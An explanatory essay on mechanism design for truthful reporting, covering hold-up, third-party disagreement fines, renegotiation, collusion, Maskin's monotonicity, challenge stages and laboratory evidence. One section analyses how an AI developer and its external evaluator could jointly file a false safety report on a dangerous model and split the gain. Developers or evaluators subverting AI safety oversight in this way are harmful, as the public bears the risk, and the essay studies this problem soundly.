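# Third-party fines and truthful reporting when the parties can collude or renegotiate

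## Why truthful reports need enforcement

Mechanism design is the part of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would bring it about. Maskin (2007) calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*. One of its standing problems concerns facts that two parties know and nobody else can check. For example, a supplier and a customer both know whether the supplier took the trouble to adapt a product, and a company and its auditor both know what the audit found. A judge or regulator who has to act on such a fact depends on their reports, and either party may have reason to lie. Since the 1970s economists have asked whether the right payments can make the reports truthful. A recurring proposal is a fine paid to a third party, a person or fund outside the relationship that does not know the facts.

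*Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) uses the example of an architect and a builder whose building's quality depends on the design, the builder's skill and luck. Both know how much each factor contributed. An outsider can judge the finished building but cannot tell a clever design built badly from a dull one built well. Economists call such facts observable but not verifiable, meaning that the parties know them but cannot prove them to a court. The *state* is whatever the parties know and have to report, which here is the design, the skill and the luck.

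### The hold-up problem

A court can enforce a clause only if it can tell whether the clause's condition holds. For example, a seller makes a good for one particular buyer, who values it at 100. Production costs nothing. Before production, the seller can spend 30 on adapting the good to the buyer's needs, which raises its value to 150. The buyer can see whether the seller did so, but a court can't. The buyer and seller bargain over the price afterwards and split the value equally.

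If the seller does not invest, each side gets 50. If he does, each side gets 75, but the seller has already spent 30 on the investment and ends up with 45. So he does not invest, and the total surplus is 100 instead of 150 - 30 = 120, a loss of 20.

| | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment, bargained price of 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Investment, bargained price of 75 | 45 | 75 | 120 |
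| Investment, enforceable price of 90 | 60 | 60 | 120 |

This is the hold-up problem. The survey of contract theory in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) describes it as independent parties holding back investments in their relationship for fear of a poor return. The seller pays the whole cost and collects half the gain, so he invests only when the gain is at least twice the cost. Here the gain is 50 and the cost is 30, so he does not invest.

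Agreeing on a fixed price in advance does not help, because a seller who will receive 75 whether or not he invests is better off keeping his 30. Promising to reimburse him does not help either, because he could claim the 30 without spending it. A price that depends on the investment would help, say 90 if he invested and 50 if he did not. He would then earn 60 by investing and 50 by not investing, and the buyer would also gain 10. This outcome, shown in the last row of the table, is the *first best*, the largest total gain the contracting parties could achieve if a court could enforce terms based on every relevant fact. The court here cannot enforce such a price, because it cannot tell whether he invested.

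In 1986, Grossman and Hart proposed a different remedy, which was to change who owns the assets. A party that owns the machines can take them elsewhere, so it bargains from a stronger position. In the example, a seller who could count on more than 60% of the value would invest. But the buyer may need to invest too, and according to the Academy's survey, giving an asset to one party strengthens that party's incentive and weakens the other's. If ownership can't give both parties enough incentive, a natural alternative is to ask the two of them, since they know the facts.

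### Asking the parties

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that determines actions and payments based on the messages people send. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1960, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007). Auctions, elections and contracts are all mechanisms. Maskin points out that with contracts, the people bound by the rules also design them.

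Suppose the buyer and the seller agree that each will report whether the investment took place. The price is 90 if both report that it did and 50 if both report that it did not. If they disagree, a coin toss picks between the two prices. The seller prefers 90 to 50 whether or not he invested, so he always reports an investment, and the buyer always denies it. The price then averages 70 whether or not he invested. The seller earns an average of 70 if he doesn't invest and 40 if he does, so the reports give him no reason to invest.

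Maskin has an example in which careful rules do better. An energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, who both know which of two states they are in. The authority does not know. Their rankings, best first, are these:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |

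The authority wants a fuel that is the first or second choice of both, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Asking for the state and tossing a coin over disagreements fails here as well, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both. So the authority has Alice pick a row and Bob pick a column:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: top | oil | coal |
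| Alice: bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with left whatever Alice picks, since he ranks oil above coal and nuclear above gas. Alice expects him to pick left, so she picks top because she prefers oil to nuclear. In state 2, Alice does better with bottom whatever Bob picks, and Bob then picks right. The authority gets oil in the first state and gas in the second without learning which state occurred.

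Each of these pairs of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The rules work because Alice and Bob rank the unwanted fuels differently in the two states. The buyer's and seller's preferences differ less between states, since the seller always prefers to receive more money and the buyer always prefers to pay less. Only the good's value to the buyer changes, from 100 in one state to 150 in the other, and some of the cleverer schemes work by making him stake money on that value.

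When people move in turn, some Nash equilibria depend on threats that would not be carried out. Suppose the seller names a price for the unimproved good, which is worth 100 to the buyer, and the buyer has announced that he will refuse anything above 10. If the seller believes him and asks for 10, neither can gain by changing only his own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the buyer is bluffing, since he would pay 60 if the seller asked for it. *Subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules out such bluffs by requiring every plan to remain the best choice at every point the game could reach, even those it never does. One usually finds it by working backwards from the last move.

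There is also the possibility of more than one equilibrium. Suppose the contract fines both parties when their reports differ. If the seller has invested and each expects the other to say so, each does best to tell the truth. But if each expects the other to deny the investment, each does best to deny it too. The same rules support an honest outcome and a dishonest one. *Weak implementation* means that a mechanism has an equilibrium with the desired outcome, and *full implementation* means that all its equilibria have it. (The usage varies. For the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in its 2007 survey, even "weak" implementation requires every equilibrium to be optimal.)

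The equilibria of a single mechanism can have very different outcomes. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices and trade where the bid is higher than the asking price. The 2007 survey cites a finding that this auction has infinitely many equilibria, ranging from as good as private information allows to no gain at all. A theorem called the revelation principle shows that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also be reached through honest reporting in some mechanism where people report what they know and honesty is an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't establish what other equilibria that mechanism has.

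### Renegotiation, collusion and side contracts

So far the parties could not change their contract. In practice, they can agree to change it if they both dislike what it prescribes, which is called *renegotiation*. This seriously weakens reporting schemes, because the obvious way to punish two people for contradicting each other is to prescribe something bad for both, which they can then agree to change.

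Suppose a contract cancels the sale if the reports disagree. The seller invests, and the honest price is 90, which leaves the buyer 60. If the buyer falsely denies the investment, the contract cancels the sale. That would waste a good worth 150, so the two renegotiate and split the 150 equally. The buyer gets 75, which is 15 more than from telling the truth. The seller anticipates this and expects 75 - 30 = 45 if he invests and 50 if he does not, so he is better off not investing, as he was without the contract.

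Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, made this difficulty central to the theory. They let the parties exchange messages after the investment and assumed that the parties could not commit to not renegotiating. Under these assumptions, the parties generally could not reach the first best, and in some cases no elaborate scheme could improve on a simple pair of prices. Other economists recovered the first best by changing the assumptions. In its 2016 survey, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences regarded the wider argument as unsettled and added that sophisticated message schemes do not appear in real contracts, which is a reason to be cautious about proposing one.

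Cash fines that one party pays the other cannot replace the cancelled sale, because whatever one loses the other gains. To make both worse off at once without wasting anything, they must pay a third party. This creates a new danger, because the third party benefits from fines and so has an interest in their being imposed. In the architect's case, the third party could promise the builder a share of whatever the architect has to pay.

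*Collusion* covers any coordinated behaviour by some of the parties against the purpose of the mechanism, even without an agreement. The 2007 survey describes auctions of divisible goods in which each bidder bids aggressively for anything less than the share he expects. This deters the others from trying to win more, so the bidders divide the goods at a very low price. A *side contract* is a more deliberate form of collusion, a secret and enforceable deal about messages or payments. The damage it can do depends on what it can enforce. Baliga and Sjöström's optimism about third parties rests on what they call the symmetry assumption, that a side contract is subject to the same limits of proof and secrecy as the original contract.

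### A false report on a dangerous AI model

The second example has the same information problem but a different victim. A developer has trained an AI model, and an external evaluator has tested it. Both know that the model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, but the regulator can find out only from the report. If the model is reported to be below the threshold, the developer gains 100, perhaps from an earlier release.

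The evaluator gains nothing directly from a false report, but the developer gains 100 and can share it. If the developer gives the evaluator 20 and keeps 80, both are ahead. Economists have studied such deals between supervisors and regulated firms for decades. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions inside an organisation can considerably reduce both supervision and communication. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a deal to misrepresent what supervision found from an earlier deal to stop supervising. Here the deal would be of the first kind, because the tests are done and both sides know the result. An evaluator paid not to run the decisive test would have no result to hide, so that deal may be harder to punish.

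In the buyer and seller's case, a lie harms one of the contracting parties. If the buyer denies an investment that took place, the price falls from 90 to 50, and the seller loses the 40 that the buyer saves. The seller knows the truth and has a strong reason to contradict him. Because the lie creates no money for the two to share, Baliga and Sjöström can dismiss a secret deal between the buyer and seller in a footnote as evidently no problem.

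The false safety report harms outsiders. Suppose the early release does 1,000 worth of expected damage to the public but leaves the developer and the evaluator 100 better off between them. Neither takes the public's loss into account, so neither has a reason to contradict the other, and because they agree, they never pay a fine for disagreement. The usual standard of success, the first best, counts only gains to the contracting parties. If those are the developer and the evaluator, the false report is the first best. The regulator therefore has to design the rules on behalf of people outside the contract.

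Some lies harm a contracting party and others harm outsiders, and both kinds can occur in one industry. An evaluator who threatens to fail a safe AI model unless the developer pays is harming a contracting party, and the developer will protest. A buyer and seller who understate a price to the tax office are harming outsiders. A scheme that works well against one kind of lie may do nothing about the other.

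### The designer's decisions

Anyone who wants truthful reports in either setting has to make a series of choices, and the earlier ones limit the later ones:

1. How to test a report: by comparing it with a second report and fining both parties if the two differ, or by letting one party challenge the other at a price.
2. Who receives the fines, given that the parties may renegotiate any punishment that hurts them both.
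3. How to keep the recipient from striking a secret deal with one of the people who might have to pay.
4. Whether payments should depend on messages alone or also on something any court can see, such as the total output of a team.
5. What to do if both informed parties prefer the same false report, so that comparing their reports reveals nothing.
6. How large to make the fines when honest people can be mistaken and nobody can pay more than they have.
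7. In the AI case, who chooses and pays the evaluator, and what penalties the law should attach to a false report.

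## Fining both parties when their reports disagree

The simplest way to check a report is to ask for a second one and make disagreement expensive for both parties. Baliga and Sjöström build their scheme on this idea. A version for the buyer and seller runs as follows:

1. When they sign the contract, the buyer pays the seller a fixed sum of 15.
2. The seller decides whether to spend 30 on adapting the good, and the buyer sees what he does.
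3. Each reports whether the seller invested, without seeing the other's answer.
4. If both say he invested, nobody pays anything. If both say he did not, the seller pays the buyer an amount F1. If the reports differ, each pays a disagreement fine, F2, to the third party.
5. The two bargain over the price and split the good's value equally, as they would without a contract.

The reports affect payments but not the sale. In Baliga and Sjöström's version, the contract prescribes no trade regardless of what the parties report, and the parties then negotiate a sale because both gain from one.

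### Choosing the two amounts

Before counting the fixed sum, a seller who invests gets 75 - 30 = 45, and a seller who does not invest, and admits it, gets 50 - F1. So he invests if F1 is more than 5. The fine can be this small because he already recovers 25 of the 30 he spends through bargaining, and F1 only has to cover the rest.

F2 must exceed F1 for the reports to be truthful, because a seller who did not invest pays F1 if he admits it and F2 if he contradicts a truthful buyer. With F1 = 10 and F2 = 20, the seller gets 45 if he invests and 40 if he does not.

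But he would have had 50 with no contract, so he would refuse to sign one that left him with 45. This is the reason for the fixed sum. Any amount between 5 and 25 makes both parties better off than they would be without a contract, and 15 splits the gain equally, leaving each with 60 instead of 50. The seller keeps the 15 whether or not he invests, so it doesn't affect his decision. (In Baliga and Sjöström's version the buyer pays this sum only if both report efficient investment, so a seller who admits to underinvesting loses it as well.)

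The table shows what each party ends up with, after the fixed sum and the cost of any investment. The seller's payoff comes first.

| Reports | Seller invested | Seller did not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Both say he invested | 60, 60 | 65, 35 |
| Only the seller says he invested | 40, 40 | 45, 15 |
| Only the buyer says he invested | 40, 40 | 45, 15 |
| Both say he did not invest | 50, 70 | 55, 45 |

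A party who lies while the other is honest ends up worse off. If the seller invested, either party who denies it drops from 60 to 40. If he did not invest, a seller who claims he did drops from 55 to 45, and a buyer who says the same drops from 45 to 15. The seller therefore expects 60 from investing and 55 from not investing, so he invests. Nobody pays a fine, and the third party receives nothing.

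Baliga and Sjöström prove that suitable values of F1 and F2 exist even when both parties have investments to make. If F2 is large enough, each party does best to report honestly when the other does. Once both expect honest reports, a large enough F1 makes each invest efficiently. If only one party underinvests, that party pays F1 to the other. If both underinvest, neither pays, but each still has a reason to invest efficiently because doing so would let it collect F1 from the other.

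### The false consensus

In each of the four cases above, only one party lied. Suppose instead that the seller did not invest but both parties say he did. The seller has 65 and the buyer has 35. If only the buyer switches to the truth, the reports differ and the buyer drops to 15. If only the seller switches, the seller drops to 45. Neither gains by switching alone, so the shared lie is also an equilibrium.

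The scheme can fail completely if the seller expects the buyer to go along with a false report. The seller then gets 65 by not investing and 60 by investing, so he does not invest. The buyer gets 35, compared with the 50 he would have had without a contract.

The opposite lie, in which the seller invests and both parties deny it, is also an equilibrium. A seller who expects a denial whether or not he invests gets 50 by investing and 55 by not investing, so this expectation also stops him from investing.

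Larger fines don't stop both parties from telling the same lie. The third party can't tell who is lying when their reports disagree, so it fines an honest party as much as a liar. If F2, the fine on each party, rises from 20 to 200, a buyer who contradicts the shared lie loses 200 instead of 20.

Each party's best report also depends on how likely he thinks the other is to tell the truth. Suppose the seller did not invest, and neither party knows what the other will say. With F2 at 20, the buyer does best to tell the truth if he thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the seller will. For the seller to do the same, he must think the chance that the buyer will is more than 67%. With F2 at 200, the thresholds are about 49% and 51%. The higher fine makes the seller more willing to confess and the buyer less willing to accuse him, and both end up trying to guess what the other will say.

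No other choice of F1 and F2 would do better. By the time the parties report, the seller has already made his decision, and each party will get half the good's value whatever they say. The reports can affect only money, and each party wants more of it in both states. In every row of the table, the seller has 5 more if he did not invest than if he did, and the buyer has 25 less. So a change in either report changes each party's payoff by the same amount in both states. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, state the general principle that if everyone's preferences over the outcomes are the same in two states, the states are strategically equivalent, and no mechanism can have different equilibria in them. Any pair of reports that is an equilibrium when the seller invested is therefore also an equilibrium when he did not.

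To get around this, the designer must let the reports affect something whose value to the parties depends on the state. Challenge stages do this by offering terms of trade that are attractive only if the good is worth a certain amount. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that mechanisms with at most three stages can work even with two people. Baliga and Sjöström keep their fines and remove the bad equilibria with an integer game, an extra round of announcements before the parties invest.

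### Reasons to expect the truth anyway

People who have to give matching answers without conferring need something to coordinate on, and the truth is an obvious choice. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, calls truth-telling an appealing "focal point" of such mechanisms and suggests that it makes their equilibria easier to learn. The wording of the question may matter too. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, note that behaviour in experiments depends even on how strategies are labelled, and that explaining a mechanism to its users may be an important part of designing it. Asking "Did the seller adapt the good?" draws the parties' attention to the truth, unlike telling them to "choose A or B".

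The parties' conflicting interests also help, because each shared lie benefits one party at the other's expense. If the seller did not invest, falsely reporting together that he did saves him the 10 he would have paid the buyer. If he did invest, denying it together costs him 10, which goes to the buyer.

However, the party who benefits from a false report can try to persuade the other to match it. The seller could announce in advance that he will claim to have invested whatever happens. If the buyer believes him, the buyer does best to report the same, and the seller then does best to keep his word. But the buyer could reply that he will report only what he saw, and the payments don't determine which of them gives way. Truthful reporting seems a reasonable prediction for strangers who answer a plain question once and separately, but less so for long-standing partners who are used to submitting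 matching reports.

A mild dislike of lying is not enough to make the buyer tell the truth under the disagreement fine. If the seller lies, a buyer who would give up 1 to avoid lying still loses 20 by contradicting him, so he goes along with the lie. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, use a different simple mechanism and show that an arbitrarily small preference for honesty lets it achieve full implementation with two or more people, when a condition they call separable punishment holds.

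### Maskin's result for three or more people

The idea of comparing the reports of people who all know the state comes from Eric Maskin's work on Nash implementation. He circulated his main theorem in 1977 and published it in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999). He asked which goals a planner who does not know the state can fully implement in Nash equilibrium, so a false consensus would count as a failure.

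The central condition is *monotonicity*. Suppose an outcome is desirable in one state, and in a second state no alternative has moved above it in anyone's ranking. Monotonicity requires the outcome to be desirable in the second state too. To see why the condition is necessary, take an equilibrium that produces the outcome in the first state. Nobody can get an outcome they prefer by changing their message. This is still true in the second state, because no alternative has moved above the outcome, so the same messages are still an equilibrium.

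The disagreement scheme violates monotonicity. The designer wants the seller to pay nothing if he invested and to pay F1 if he did not, but neither party's ranking of the payments changes between the two states.

Maskin also showed that with three or more people, monotonicity is sufficient if a condition called *no veto power* also holds. This condition requires an outcome to count as desirable if everyone except perhaps one person ranks it first. Maskin and Sjostrom prove the result with a mechanism in which each person names a state, an outcome and a number. If everyone names the same state and the same outcome, and that outcome is desirable in that state, the planner chooses it. If exactly one person dissents, the planner chooses the dissenter's outcome only if the dissenter would like it no better than the others' outcome in the state the others reported. If the disagreement is wider,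 the planner uses the numbers to choose the outcome.

The energy authority's choice of fuel shows how this breaks a false consensus. Suppose there is a third consumer, Carol, who also knows the state. The true state is 2, but all three consumers report state 1 and name oil, the right fuel for state 1. Alice can now ask for nuclear power. The authority grants her request because nuclear power is her last choice in the reported state, and she makes the request because it is her first choice in the true state, so the false consensus is no longer an equilibrium. If the true state were 1, she would not object to the consensus, because the authority would let her replace oil only with coal or nuclear power, both of which she likes less.

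The buyer has no such request to make under the disagreement scheme. There is no payment that he would reject if the seller had invested but accept if the seller had not.

### Why two reporters are harder than three

When three informed people report and only one dissents, the authority can identify the dissenter because the other two agree. Suppose the seller's foreman also knew whether the seller had invested. If the buyer denied the investment but the seller and the foreman confirmed it, the contract could follow the majority. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that with at least three informed people, a planner who ignores a single dissenter makes it an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth, without any fines.

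This rule also has equilibria in which everyone lies, since nobody can overturn a unanimous lie alone. But dissent now costs nothing, so a slight preference for honesty would be enough to make someone tell the truth, even if the outcome stayed the same. Two reporters who gain from a lie could still outvote the third. The third party who collects the fines cannot be the extra reporter, because they do not know whether the seller invested.

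With only two reporters, a contradiction doesn't reveal who is lying. Suppose the seller says he invested and the buyer says he did not. Either of them could be lying, so the contract has to deter both lies with the same payments. To deter the seller, the disagreement must cost him at least the 10 he would have paid for confessing. To deter the buyer, it must leave him no better off than if he had confirmed the investment, so he cannot receive any of that 10, and it has to go to a third party.

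The opposite contradiction, where the seller says he did not invest and the buyer says he did, is easier to handle. A payment of 5 from the seller to the buyer would deter either from lying. The seller would lose 5 by falsely denying his investment, and the buyer would get 5 instead of 10 by falsely confirming one. The example therefore doesn't require fining both parties F2 for every contradiction, though that rule is simpler to write down. Cutting the buyer's fine would make it cheaper for him to contradict the seller truthfully, but also cheaper to deny a real investment.

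Maskin and Moore analyse a buyer-seller problem with the same structure but no third party. If both parties are risk-neutral, can renegotiate and split the gains equally, no contract can raise the seller's revenue by more than half of what his investment adds to the good's value. Here that limit is 25, less than the investment's cost of 30. The disagreement scheme adds F1 to the increase in revenue, bringing it to 35. This works because the threatened fines would go to a third party.

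Before 1990 there was no general result on which goals two people could implement in Nash equilibrium. Moore and Repullo (1990) treated this case in *Nash Implementation*. One requirement is that for any two contradictory reports, some outcome must deter both people, because either could have caused the contradiction. Money usually makes such an outcome easy to find, because a large enough fine hurts anyone. But Maskin and Sjostrom report a theorem that if the two people might rank the outcomes in any order, the only implementable rules that never choose an outcome when both prefer another are those that let one person dictate.

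### What to check before using the scheme

The designer should recalculate F1 under less favourable assumptions, because the threshold of 5 depends on an equal split of the good's value. If the buyer bargains harder and the seller gets only 30%, the seller has 45 - 30 = 15 if he invests and 30 - F1 if he does not. F1 must then exceed 15, so an F1 of 10 would be too small, and F2 has to rise with it. Both parties must also be able to pay the fines, and both must know the facts well enough that honest reports will match, or honest people will be fined. Baliga and Sjöström's theorem has the parties report the entire state, including how luck turned out. In practice it would be safer to ask only about the fact that determines the payment, because every extra detail is another chance for honest people to contradict each other.

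The designer should also list every report the two parties could agree on and work out who would gain from each. If every false report would hurt one of them, that party has a reason to insist on the truth. But if a developer and an evaluator would both gain from the same false safety report, neither has that reason. A fine for disagreement would then penalise either of them for being honest while the other lied.

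It also helps to find out what the parties expect of each other, for example by trying the exact questions on people in a similar position who have money at stake and can talk beforehand. If these people settle on "he invested" whether or not he did, the buyer would be better off without the contract.

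## Letting one party challenge the other's report

Under a disagreement fine, a buyer loses money by exposing a shared lie. A challenge stage instead pays one party to expose the other. In Moore and Repullo's general design, one party reports, the other may challenge the report, and the challenged party then faces a choice that an honest person and a liar would make differently.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (2018), tested a small version that they adapted from an example by Hart and Moore. A seller has a good that is worth either 70 or 20 to the buyer. Both know which, but a court can't tell. They want to trade at half the value, so at 35 or at 10. Their contract has three stages:

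1. The buyer announces "high" or "low".
2. The seller can accept the announcement, in which case they trade at 35 or 10. Or he can challenge it, in which case the buyer pays a fine of 25 to a third party.
3. A challenged buyer gets a new offer. He can have the good for 25 if he said "low" and for 75 if he said "high". If he accepts, the third party passes his fine on to the seller. If he refuses, the seller also pays 25 to the third party, who keeps both fines and destroys the good.

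The table shows what each party ends up with, the buyer first.

| | Good worth 70 | Good worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "High", no challenge | 35, 35 | -15, 35 |
| "High", challenged, buyer pays 75 | -30, 100 | -80, 100 |
| "High", challenged, buyer refuses | -25, -25 | -25, -25 |
| "Low", no challenge | 60, 10 | 10, 10 |
| "Low", challenged, buyer pays 25 | 20, 50 | -30, 50 |
| "Low", challenged, buyer refuses | -25, -25 | -25, -25 |

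### Working backwards from the last choice

Suppose the good is worth 70 and the buyer says "low". If the seller challenges him, the buyer loses the 25 fine whatever he does next, so he buys, because paying 25 for a good worth 70 is better than getting nothing. The seller can foresee this, so he challenges, which brings him 50 from the price and the fine instead of the 10 he would get by staying silent. The buyer can foresee the challenge, and he says "high" because lying would leave him with 20 and telling the truth leaves him with 35.

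If the good is worth 20 and the buyer truthfully says "low", he will refuse to pay 25 for it. A challenge would then cost the seller 25 as well as the sale, so he does not challenge. The seller also never gains by challenging "high", because no buyer would pay 75. Truthful reporting is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, and nobody pays a fine.

The fine has to be more than 10 for this to work. Without a fine, a liar would buy a good worth 70 for 25 and gain 45, which is 10 more than he gets by being honest.

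The third party gains nothing from a justified challenge and 50 from an unfounded one. An honest buyer whom the seller challenges never gets his 25 back, even though his refusal supports his report, and this mattered a great deal in the laboratory.

In Moore and Repullo's general version, both parties have something to report, so the procedure runs twice with the roles exchanged. The challenger says what he thinks the truth is. The challenged party then chooses between two packages, each made up of a decision and a payment. He would prefer one if his report were true and the other if the challenge were. Moore and Repullo show that large enough fines can achieve any rule linking outcomes to the state, provided that the parties' gains and losses are limited and can be measured in money. Only one other person needs to know each party's preferences. With three or more participants, the fines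 from an unfounded challenge can go to one who is not involved in the dispute, so no outsider is needed.

The design would also solve the seller's investment problem. The contract could set the price at 90 if the buyer says the seller adapted the good, and at 50 if he says the seller did not. If the seller disputes a denial, the buyer is offered the good at 125, which he would accept only if it had been adapted and was therefore worth 150 to him rather than 100. Denying a real investment would leave the buyer with at most 25 instead of 60, so he admits it, and the seller can invest and expect to receive 90. This assumes that the two cannot renegotiate after the buyer refuses the offer.

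### A small doubt about the value

The argument requires the value to be *common knowledge*, meaning that both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. In *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) studied what happens when the value is only almost common knowledge. Their example uses different numbers, but the reasoning also works with 70 and 20.

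Suppose the two values are equally likely and each party gets a separate signal of which it is. The seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 cases and the buyer's about once in 10,000. A seller with a high signal is at first 99% sure that the good is worth 70. Now suppose that buyers always report honestly and that sellers expect them to. This cannot last, for the following reason:

1. The buyer says "low" to a seller with a high signal.
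2. The seller expects honesty, so he concludes that the buyer's signal was low.
3. The two signals conflict, and the buyer's is far more reliable. With the errors that Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues assume, the odds are now about 200 to 1 that the good is worth 20.
4. A buyer who thinks the good is worth 20 will refuse to pay 25 for it, so a challenge would probably cost the seller 25. He stays silent.
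5. A buyer with a high signal can foresee all this. If he says "low", he will get a good worth 70 for 10 instead of 35. So he lies.

A seller who trusts the buyer's report gives the buyer a reason to lie. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that when the buyer's signal is much more accurate than the seller's, no equilibrium comes close to honest reports and justified challenges, however rare errors in the signals are.

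They also construct a pattern of errors under which the buyer can always say "low" and never be challenged. The seller stays silent because he expects the buyer to refuse the offer. The buyer isn't expecting a challenge, so if one comes he may take it as a sign that the seller has a low signal. Because low signals are more reliable than high ones here, he would then believe that the good is worth 20 and refuse to pay 25. If the value were common knowledge, a buyer who knew that the good was worth 70 would accept the offer.

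Other contracts have the same problem. Making the buyer pay more for a more valuable good violates monotonicity, as the disagreement scheme did, so any mechanism with several stages that achieves such a goal must have at least one bad Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection excludes because it depends on a bluff. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that for any such mechanism with finitely many states and strategies, there are arbitrarily small doubts under which a bad equilibrium survives without any bluffing.

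Some small doubts don't do this damage. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that people typically know their own preferences better than others do, and it considers only doubts consistent with this. That restriction seems to exclude the case in which the buyer always says "low", because there the buyer's signal is no better than the seller's. But it doesn't rule out the five-step argument, which relies on the buyer being better informed.

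### What people did in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues had 348 students at the University of Melbourne play the game for money in 2009. Each student was either a buyer or a seller for all 20 rounds, which were split into two blocks of ten, and met the same partner at most once per block. A computer acted as the third party. The good was one of two containers of coloured balls, one more valuable than the other, and each player saw one ball drawn from it. In one block, all the balls in the valuable container were red and all those in the other were blue, so a single ball revealed the value. In the other block, 5% or 10% of the balls were the wrong colour. Half the sessions began with the perfect signals and half with the noisy ones.

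| | Perfect signals | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who said "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a high signal who challenged "low" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Sellers with a low signal who challenged "low" | 4.8% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Challenged buyers who accepted after a low signal and a "low" report | 2.4% | 27.7% | 30.2% |

With perfect signals, people behaved in the later stages almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged nearly every lie but only 4.1% of truthful "high" reports. More than 90% of buyers caught lying accepted the offer. At these rates, a buyer with a good worth 70 made about 33 on average by telling the truth and 23 by lying. Yet almost a third of reports about such goods were lies, and about a quarter still were in the last four rounds.

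Many buyers seem to have feared that the seller would challenge them for telling the truth. An honest buyer loses at least 25 if that happens, whereas a liar makes 20 even if caught. So a buyer who expects the seller to challenge every lie should still lie if he thinks the risk of an unfounded challenge is above 25%.

The researchers then ran 30 or 40 rounds with another 90 people and paid them for accurate predictions. On average, buyers put the chance of a challenge at 30.4% after a truthful "high" report, when it was really 9.1%, and at 58.7% after a lie, when it was really 85.0%. At these average beliefs, telling the truth had an expected payoff of about 17 and lying about 37. At the actual challenge rates, the expected payoffs were about 30 for the truth and 26 for a lie.

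Even among buyers who told the truth, 72.7% of observations showed beliefs under which lying would have earned them more. These buyers apparently told the truth because they preferred to be honest, and Kartik, Tercieux and Holden base their mechanism on this kind of preference. The researchers warn that the figure may be sensitive to errors in measuring beliefs, because accurate beliefs would be close to 0% or 100%.

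Experience did little to correct the pessimism, because a buyer who always lies never finds out what happens to honest buyers. About a quarter of the buyers in the follow-up lied in each of the last ten rounds and in at least 90% of rounds overall. These buyers told 64.2% of all the lies.

Sessions with a further 82 people, in which sellers could not challenge "high", provide better evidence that fear caused the lying. Removing this right reduced lying in both conditions, even though in theory a seller should never use it. In the second half of these sessions, the lying rate was 7.1% with perfect signals and 27.0% with 10% noise. However, these simpler rules work only if just one party's preferences depend on the state or the two parties' preferences are perfectly correlated.

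The noisy rounds only partly support the theoretical objection. Both players' signals were equally reliable, so the sellers had no reason to trust the buyer's information over their own. The theory predicts a different problem here. Suppose a buyer sees a blue ball, honestly reports "low", and is then challenged. If he assumes the seller is challenging because he saw a red ball, the good is equally likely to be worth 70 or 20. That averages 45, so the buyer pays the 25. Sellers can therefore profit from challenging honest "low" reports, and both unfounded challenges and acceptances did rise sharply.

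But in the equilibrium the researchers focus on, selfish buyers never lie. The researchers can explain the extra lying only by assuming that some buyers also want to punish sellers for challenging them. Lying was still a mistake given how often sellers actually challenged, so pessimistic beliefs must again have played a part. The share of buyers who thought a lie would always bring a challenge fell from 42.4% with perfect signals to 25.4% with noisy ones. In four more sessions with 82 people, signals that were wrong 1% of the time produced about as much lying as signals that were wrong 5% of the time.

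The participants were strangers who could not talk to each other. Maskin suggested to the researchers that parties who write their own contract would discuss how to use it, which might make buyers less afraid of unfounded challenges. The researchers accepted the point and proposed testing it.

### Retaliation against justified challenges

A buyer caught lying can refuse the offer out of spite. In the example, refusing leaves him with a loss of 25 instead of a gain of 20, which costs him 45. The seller loses 25 instead of gaining 50, which costs him 75. The buyer therefore pays 60 cents for each dollar of harm to the seller. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues chose the amounts to make such revenge expensive, because they wanted to study beliefs and doubts separately.

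Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines led people to retaliate against justified challenges. Such retaliation undermines the mechanism even if everybody knows the value, because a seller who expects it becomes reluctant to challenge, which makes lying safer.

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues used data from Fehr, Powell and Wilkening's *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), an earlier version of the same research, to estimate how much people would pay for revenge. People were willing to give up between 17 and 46 cents to destroy a dollar of a seller's money after a legitimate challenge. Revenge cost more than that in the Melbourne game, at 60 cents per dollar, but a larger fine would bring the price into that range. If the fine were 50 instead of 25, refusing would still cost the buyer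 45, because he has already paid the fine, but it would cost the seller 125. Revenge would then cost 36 cents per dollar, and with a fine of 100 it would cost 20. Moore and Repullo's proof needs fines to be large enough, but in practice very large fines can cause problems by making revenge cheaper.

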